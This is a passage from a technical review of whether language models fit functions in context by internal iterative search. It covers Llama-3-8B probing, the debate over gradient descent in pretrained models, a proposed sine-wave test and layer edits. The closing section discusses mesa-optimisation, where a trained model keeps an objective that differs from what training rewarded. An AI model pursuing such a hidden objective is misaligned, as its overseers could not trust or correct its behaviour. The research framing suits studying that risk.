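In the four tasks in the middle row, the model labelled most points correctly but described a rule that would have drawn a different boundary, so it must have produced the labels in some other way. Similarly, Claude 3 Opus wrote out a regression equation on Friedman #2, then gave a far better answer than the equation yields. A model's description of its method as gradient descent or nearest neighbours is therefore poor evidence that it used that method.

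### A search inside Llama-3-8B

*Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models* describes an attempt to find the model's method in its internal numbers as well as its outputs. The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, and 100 sequences of 25 examples. It compared the model with three crude rules and 21 regression methods from scikit-learn, including ridge regression, small neural networks, random forests and several kinds of nearest neighbours.

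According to the write-up, the model's squared error on about half the sequences was 20–30% lower than that of the best classical method tested. On the rest, it was within 10% of the error of nearest neighbours. This split could be luck, because each prompt has only one query and any fixed method will win some single-query comparisons and lose others. It is therefore weak evidence for the write-up's suggestion that the model may use different strategies for different inputs. The comparison also omits linear regression on products of inputs, the strongest classical method on Friedman #2.

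It is also unclear which function the model was fitting, because of the mismatch mentioned earlier between the text (Friedman #2) and the comparison code ("original2"). The code for the next step, the layer analysis, does load Friedman #2, but with 19 examples instead of 25. That step separates low-error from high-error sequences, but its list of 61 low-error sequences differs from the 43 that the comparison printed, so the two groups may not match the sequences on which the model actually did well and badly.

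The layer analysis compares two candidate answers, such as the predictions of two regression methods, by their logit difference. This is the log of the probability the model gives one answer minus the log of the probability it gives the other. Tracking the difference through the layers shows where the model starts to favour one answer. Comparisons with simple rules, such as the average of the known outputs, were the most informative. The difference changed most sharply in layers 27 to 31, the last five of the model's 32 layers (counting from 0), and mainly in the small networks between the attention operations.

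Almost any method would probably produce a late change, because the final layers have to turn a result into digits. The answer may become readable there even if the model computed it earlier. A kernel average, a recalled formula and an iterative fit in earlier layers could all produce the same plot.

The last step was to train probes on the model's internal activations. Even probes with two or three layers gave no strong evidence of any known regression method. This result is hard to interpret because the write-up gives no accuracy figures. A probe can also miss a method if it is trained to predict a quantity the model doesn't store. For example, the network in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues never stores the fitted parameters. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because a probe with several layers might do part of the regression itself.

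The conclusion that there was no clear evidence of learned optimisation fits poorly with the hint that prompted the investigation, and with a passage on safety that treats the internal optimiser as already found.

### The case against gradient descent in pretrained models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that this equivalence holds on any task for the weights that ordinary pretraining produces. Results from transformers with hand-written weights, or from transformers trained for the purpose, support only the weaker claim.

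Their main argument against the stronger claim is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on the average loss, as explained earlier, does not. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, both must react to reordering in the same way. They gave LLaMA-7B, an earlier model from Meta, eight news articles labelled with their topics, in ten different orders. The order changed the model's output probabilities far more than it did when they fine-tuned the model (trained its weights further) on the same examples.

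Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that this objection applies only when gradient descent uses all the examples at once, not one at a time. Shen and colleagues had tested SGD and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent, and the published version of their paper reports that in-context learning was much more sensitive to the order of the examples than either.

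Sensitivity to order rules out exact gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not every method related to it. In models like LLaMA, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. If such a model ran the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, it would correct its error on an early example without using the later ones. From the second layer on, the result could then depend on the order of the examples, even though each layer still took something close to a gradient step.

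Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. The lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders were more alike than the lists from a prompt and a fine-tuned model. Part of this gap may come from the small number of fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on news topics with eight examples and 69% with 512.

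A further objection is that the hand-written key and query matrices would be over 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's actual matrices are much denser. This objection is less convincing because a network can store the same numbers in a rotated coordinate system, where the same computation needs dense matrices.

Deutch and colleagues reject the argument from order, but they too found little support for the stronger claim. They re-examined a report by Dai and colleagues that examples in a prompt change a model's internal numbers in much the same direction as fine-tuning does. Dai and colleagues had measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. But they had rescaled the numbers before taking the difference, which can create similarity where none exists. After this rescaling, two large enough random changes would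 score 0.25, while the real model averaged 0.187 over six tasks in the repeat experiment.

Without the rescaling, a trained model scored 0.086 on average over five tasks, and a model with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored 0.088. The trained model did better on a second measure, which compares changes in attention (0.22 against 0.15), but neither measure shows a close match.

Deutch and colleagues also note that a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas fine-tuning changes each layer with gradients passed back from later ones. They designed a variant of gradient descent that has the same limit as the forward pass by giving each layer its own prediction error. The variant raised the similarity of the internal changes from 0.102 to 0.167 over the six tasks, though they warn that its larger steps might account for the gain.

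Their most important point for nonlinear regression is that "gradient descent" has two meanings in this literature. Dai and colleagues meant training the language model's own billions of weights. Von Oswald and colleagues meant fitting a small function, such as ŷ = wx, whose current state exists only in temporary values computed during the forward pass. Evidence against the first kind is mostly not evidence against the second. Shen and colleagues did try to test the second kind by fine-tuning one weight matrix in a single layer, but they could not search every part of the model that might play this role, and such a fit may not correspond to any change in the stored weights. The experiments in both papers also used text classification, so they do not directly test how a model predicts a curve from numbers.

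## What result would show that a model is searching iteratively?

Showing that a model is searching iteratively would require a task on which iterative search gives different answers from other plausible methods, along with measurements of what happens between the model's layers. A good prediction is not enough, because methods that don't search can make the same one.

### How much a pass or a fail tells us

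A result supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if an alternative is. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by it gives the updated odds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance a model fits functions iteratively. Given plenty of examples from a smooth curve, an iterative fitter would predict well 90% of the time, and a model using another method 80% of the time. A good prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the 30% to only about 33%. The successes that Vacareanu and colleagues report on smooth functions are similarly weak evidence of iterative search, since several non-iterative methods also do well on them.

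Suppose that on a harder curve an iterative fitter succeeds 30% of the time and the other methods 5%. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 70/95, which lowers the prior probability of iterative search from 30% to 24%. The drop is small because real optimisers also fail when they start in the wrong basin or run out of steps. A success has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability from 30% to 72%.

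That last figure depends on which rival methods are considered. Suppose a third of the probability for "another method" belongs to a network that scores many candidate functions in parallel, and such a network succeeds 90% of the time. The rivals together then succeed 33% of the time, the ratio drops to 0.9, and the same success becomes very slight evidence against iteration.

Reliable success on a loss surface with many local minima also counts against plain gradient descent from one starting guess, which is the simplest kind of iteration and the optimiser that most of the literature describes. Someone who argues for an internal optimiser might still present such a success as the best evidence available.

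### One wave in several versions

A wave a·sin(ωx + ρ) suits a test because small changes to the prompt make it easy for some methods and hard for others. In the hard version, the prompt lists 50 noise-free examples with random inputs between 0 and 100. The height a, frequency ω and shift ρ are new in every prompt, with ω between 0 and 3. When ω = 2, the wave completes about 32 cycles over the input range, which leaves fewer than two examples per cycle, so averaging the query's neighbours is useless.

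A slow wave with ω = 0.1 is a good comparison because the same 50 inputs then provide about 31 examples per cycle. Averaging nearby examples works for a query inside the input range but not for one outside it, such as x = 120.

In another version, the prompt gives the frequency, so the model only has to find the weights on two known columns, which is a linear problem. A model that fails this version can't do the easy part of the task, so its failure with an unknown frequency would not be evidence about whether it searches.

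If the inputs are evenly spaced, a model can find the answer without searching. With inputs at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 98, and a query at 100, Prony's method gives the output in closed form. An even simpler method is to copy the output from eleven lines earlier. At a frequency of 2, eleven gaps of 2 span 44 radians, which is close to seven full cycles (43.98 radians), so the copied output would be off by at most 2% of the wave's amplitude. The query also has to stay on the grid, because a wave with a frequency of about 1.14 fits the same examples and differs only between grid points.

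The last change is to add a hint to the prompt, which says that the frequency is roughly 2.03 in one version and roughly 2.08 in another. The basin of attraction extends only about 0.063 to either side of the true frequency, 2, if the height and shift are refitted at each step. Descent from 2.03 therefore reaches 2, while descent from 2.08 ends at the nearest false minimum, at about 2.09, where the best-fitting wave has only 22% of the true height. An optimiser trapped there would give predictions that are much too flat.

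The table lists what each method would do. "Right" means within a tenth of the wave's height, and "averaging" means Bayesian averaging over many candidate waves.

| Version | Descent from one start | Many starts or a grid | Kernel smoothing | Averaging | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave, query inside the range | depends on the start | right | right | right | wrong |
| Slow wave, query outside | depends on the start | right | wrong | right | wrong |
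| Fast wave, frequency given | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Fast wave, even inputs, next grid point | rarely right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Fast wave, irregular inputs | rarely right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Same, with the hint 2.03 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Same, with the hint 2.08 | wrong, too flat | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Recalling a memorized function fails in every case because the constants are new each time. Recall would work on a familiar function such as sin x, which is a good reason to avoid round numbers for the constants.

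A fixed starting guess lies in the right basin for about 4% of the frequencies between 0 and 3. Wrong answers also sometimes pass by luck. For example, always answering zero would be within a tenth of the height about 6% of the time. Descent from one start should therefore pass roughly one hard prompt in ten. A model using this method would have less than a one in a million chance of passing eight out of ten.

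The two hints are informative only if the model uses them as starting guesses. It may ignore them, or it may use the stated frequency unchanged, which would make it miss with both hints. An optimiser would correct 2.03 and fail only with 2.08, so its answer would be right with the near hint and too flat with the far one. The other methods in the table would not easily produce that pattern.

### Telling a search from an average

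The grid and averaging columns are identical because only one wave fits the 50 noise-free examples, so choosing the best candidate gives the same result as averaging over all of them.

Searching for one function and averaging over the candidates give different predictions when the examples are ambiguous. The three points discussed earlier, (0, 0), (1, 0.841) and (2.5, 0.598), fit both sin x and a faster wave. At x = 2, sin x is 0.91 and the faster wave is −1.48. A search returns one of these values. If the two waves were the only candidates and equally likely, their average would be −0.29. A small transformer trained to minimise squared error should give the average if it can compute it.

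A language model's results are harder to interpret because it is trained to assign good probabilities to the next token. If it gave weight to both waves, it could split its probability between answers near 0.91 and answers near −1.48 and never print anything in between. Researchers would have to examine the probabilities as well as the printed answer. Even then, a search from random starting points could produce the same split.

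Enlarging the problem would also test whether the model relies on a fixed list of candidates. One wave in the hard version needs about 300 candidates, and a sum of two waves needs about 45,000 pairs. A network that still succeeded would be unlikely to hold a list of all the pairs. It could find the stronger wave first, subtract it and score the 300 candidates again, but that is already a short iterative method, since the second round uses the result of the first.

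Before giving the test to a model, researchers should run all of it on ordinary programs that use descent, a grid or a kernel average, to check that it identifies each method correctly. A similar check in the Qwen experiments of *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* showed that one scoring method could not identify kernels the experimenters had chosen themselves. Researchers should also scale the wave's heights so that each answer is a whole number short enough for the model to print as a single token, which keeps the calculation within one forward pass.

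### What to look for between the layers

An iterative method repeatedly improves a guess. If a network runs one over its layers, probes trained on each layer should recover an estimate of the frequency that gets more accurate with depth. How quickly it improves depends on the method. Near the minimum, gradient descent with a constant learning rate removes a similar fraction of the error at each step, while Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits. If the network instead scores a grid of frequencies in parallel, there is no estimate to recover until the scores are computed. The estimate then appears in one step, accurate to about half the grid spacing.

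A model's wrong answers can help show whether it is searching iteratively. For any prompt, a short program can compute the loss at every frequency and find the local minima that the examples create at wrong frequencies. If the model is descending this loss, its estimate on a failed prompt should be at one of these minima. The minima differ from prompt to prompt, so a model using another method would be unlikely to land on them repeatedly.

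A probe can read an estimate from a network that doesn't use it. In one experiment, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) used a linear probe to read two squared quantities from a trained transformer, but only one of them affected the model's answers. Erasing the information the probe relied on couldn't show which one, because accuracy collapsed for both. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) also reports a model in which a probe was informative but edits had no selective effect.

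The stronger test is to change the estimate and see whether the later layers correct it. The hand-built network of von Oswald and colleagues, which performs one gradient step per layer, shows what to expect. In the one-feature prompt from the beginning, each step removes 46.5% of the remaining error in w. If a researcher changes the numbers in all the tokens after layer 2 to match a w that is 10 too high, the network reduces the excess to 5.35 after layer 3, 2.86 after layer 4 and 0.07 after layer 10. If the researcher changes only the query's token, the later layers don't correct the change, because they compute their updates from the errors in the example tokens. The final prediction is then off by the full 16.2.

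So an edit that carries through to the answer shows that the network uses the number, while an edit that later layers correct shows that they are still fitting. For the wave with ω = 2, one could overwrite the estimate in a middle layer with 2.03 or 2.08:

- If the later layers only apply the estimate, the prediction comes from a wave of frequency 2.03 or 2.08.
- If they run gradient descent, they return 2.03 to 2 and move 2.08 to 2.09.
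- If they still have a grid of candidates to score, they return to 2 in both cases.

This is the hint experiment again, but it doesn't depend on how the model treats a sentence in the prompt.

### What researchers have done so far

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) is the closest work to this internal test. It proposes four criteria for saying that a transformer uses a method with some intermediate quantity, such as w in y = wx. A probe must be able to read the quantity from the network's activations. Models that represent the quantity better must also predict better. The quantity must explain most of the variation in some part of the network. Finally, researchers must be able to change the output predictably by changing the quantity.

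The researchers first applied the criteria to 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, trained on y = wx. A linear probe could usually read w from the larger models, but often not from the smaller ones. They then tried to make each model behave as though w were 0.5. This worked fully in 4 models, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. Some models seemed to store the square of w, and after the edit they behaved as though w were either 0.5 or −0.5.

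Next they trained 25 transformers on an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, whose frequency and time step changed from one sequence to the next. Each model received the position and velocity at evenly spaced times and predicted the next pair. The researchers compared three numerical methods. The matrix exponential, which multiplies the latest position and velocity by a 2 × 2 matrix to get the next pair, fitted best on all four criteria. When they replaced part of each network's internal state with values calculated from that matrix alone, 18 of the 25 models still predicted better than guessing. In the two models they show, changing the time step used to calculate the matrix also changed the predictions as the method implies.

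The other two methods scored moderately well on the first three criteria. To find out why, the researchers built artificial internal states using only the matrix exponential and tested them on the first and third criteria. The other methods scored about as well as before, so good scores for one method can be a by-product of another. The results were much weaker for oscillators that lose energy over time. All the models were small, with one attention head, and the data had no noise.

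Predicting the next point in this task doesn't require a search over frequencies, even though the frequency is unknown. The four entries of the table multiply known positions and velocities, so the problem is linear in those entries, and three consecutive points are usually enough to solve for them. This is the evenly spaced version of the test, which has a formula. The experiments examined how the network applies the table, but not how it worked out the table from the examples.

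| Evidence | Small transformers trained for the task | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions with unknown frequency and irregular inputs | yes, for frequencies common in training (Yadlowsky and colleagues) | tested only on formulas with fixed constants |
| An estimate or prediction that improves with depth | yes, on linear functions (Akyürek and colleagues, Fu and colleagues) | no clear sign in Llama-3-8B |
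| Edits that carry through to the answer | yes, in some models, on lines and oscillators (Kantamneni and colleagues) | none found |
| Edits that later layers correct | none found | none found |

### Models that write out their steps

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can iterate in its written text, so its success is not evidence of what it can do in a single forward pass. Such a run is still a useful control because it shows whether the model can solve the problem when it isn't limited by its number of layers.

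*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a transformer with a single linear attention layer that has to output the weights of a linear function. The paper proves that without intermediate steps, the transformer can do no better than one gradient step. With 20 examples and 10 inputs, by the paper's formula for the best learning rate, that step leaves about 35% of the squared error in the weights. The same layer can recover the weights almost exactly if it writes out successive estimates, since each pass adds a gradient step. It was trained on sequences that already contained the correct gradient steps, so it did not have to discover the method.

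Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, explicitly told GPT-3.5 to carry out gradient descent, hill climbing and grid search over ten rounds of conversation, with 3 to 48 variables. They also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored solutions and asked for better ones without naming a method. The models did best on small problems. On gradient descent, GPT-3.5's final loss was close to that of a correct run, and with six variables it was lower. Following the algorithm exactly would have given the same loss as the correct run, so a good final loss doesn't prove that a model followed the algorithm, even when it was told to.

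Newer models still fall behind ordinary software on numerical problems. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on four standard test functions. The models saw their earlier attempts with scores and proposed new ones. GPT-5-mini's relative improvement fell from 0.896 with two variables to 0.516 with ten, while two classical search methods stayed above 0.98. The language models stalled early even on the Sphere function, a plain bowl with a single minimum. They were certainly iterating and still failed, so failure is weak evidence against iteration.

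The most detailed recent study is by Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on three kinds of problem and OpenAI's o4-mini on two of them, with 30 random cases for each size. In the easiest, the model divides a power budget among communication channels to maximize the total data rate. For this problem, they compared single answers with up to five attempts, where a separate program checked each attempt and reported what was wrong. Both models reason before they reply, so even a single answer takes more than one forward pass.

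With one attempt, o4-mini produced valid allocations in about half the cases at 90 channels, and Gemini's success rate stayed above half up to about 170. With five attempts, o4-mini's rate stayed above half up to 130 channels, and Gemini's was above 90% at 200. Many failures had little to do with optimisation. On smaller problems, the allocation often had the right pattern but slightly exceeded the budget, such as a total of 60.0105 when the limit was 60. On larger problems, the models returned the wrong number of values.

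The published reasoning summaries suggest that the models don't necessarily search even when they could. In one power problem, Gemini worked out that all 50 channels should reach the same level and calculated that level directly:

(300 + 234) / 50 = 10.68

The model then rounded the allocations to whole units. It derived this closed-form solution from the structure of the problem. This is only one example, and a summary may not record the reasoning faithfully, but it shows that good performance on an optimisation problem does not prove that a model optimised iteratively, even in its written reasoning.

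Tools can move the numerical search out of the model. *In-Context Symbolic Regression* (Merler, Haitsiukevich and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Llama 3 8B searches over the shapes of formulas across many prompts, while a standard least-squares routine fits the constants from five random starting points to avoid local minima. The system explained over 99% of the variance on average across four sets of test functions, but the model never had to fit the constants itself. A test of the forward pass should therefore forbid code as well as written reasoning.

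### From a curve-fitter to a goal

If the internal tests showed that a pretrained model refines a frequency estimate layer by layer, that would count as learned optimisation under some definitions but not others.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimisation only for a trained system that searches with its own objective, and they note that training need not produce one. Later papers on transformers often use the term more narrowly. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies it to any gradient-based fitting of the prompt's data during the forward pass. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training on a certain kind of data produces a model that takes one gradient step on a least-squares loss, and treats this as verifying the mesa-optimisation hypothesis. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and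 Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports "overwhelming evidence" that transformers can solve simple tasks by mesa-optimisation in this narrow sense, but also calls for more rigorous ways to distinguish this from other in-context learning.

One gradient step from zero is a fixed formula that compares no alternatives, so it doesn't meet the 2019 definition of an optimiser, which requires a search through possibilities. A network that took many steps on a nonconvex loss would come much closer, but it would still be searching through the parameters of a small function, not through plans or actions. Its target would be the outputs in the current prompt, which the next prompt would replace. The risk described in the 2019 paper comes from an objective that a system keeps across situations and that differs from what its training rewarded. Good curve-fitting isn't evidence of such a difference,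 because fitting the examples well is usually the best way to predict the next number in the text.

A test for a departure needs a prompt where the best text prediction differs from the answer that minimises squared error over all the examples. For example, a prompt could state that three of its 50 outputs are misprints. Ignoring those rows gives the best prediction of the missing number, while minimising the squared error over all 50 means fitting the misprints too. If the model fits only the other 47, the instruction has changed what the inner process minimises, and the process looks like a subroutine that serves text prediction. If the model still fits all 50, it may have a fixed inner objective, or it may simply be bad at following the instruction. Neither outcome would show that the model has a goal beyond the prompt. Showing that would take tests in which the model chooses actions,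 as in the maze with red doors, and in which the same objective explains its choices across situations where training would have rewarded something else.
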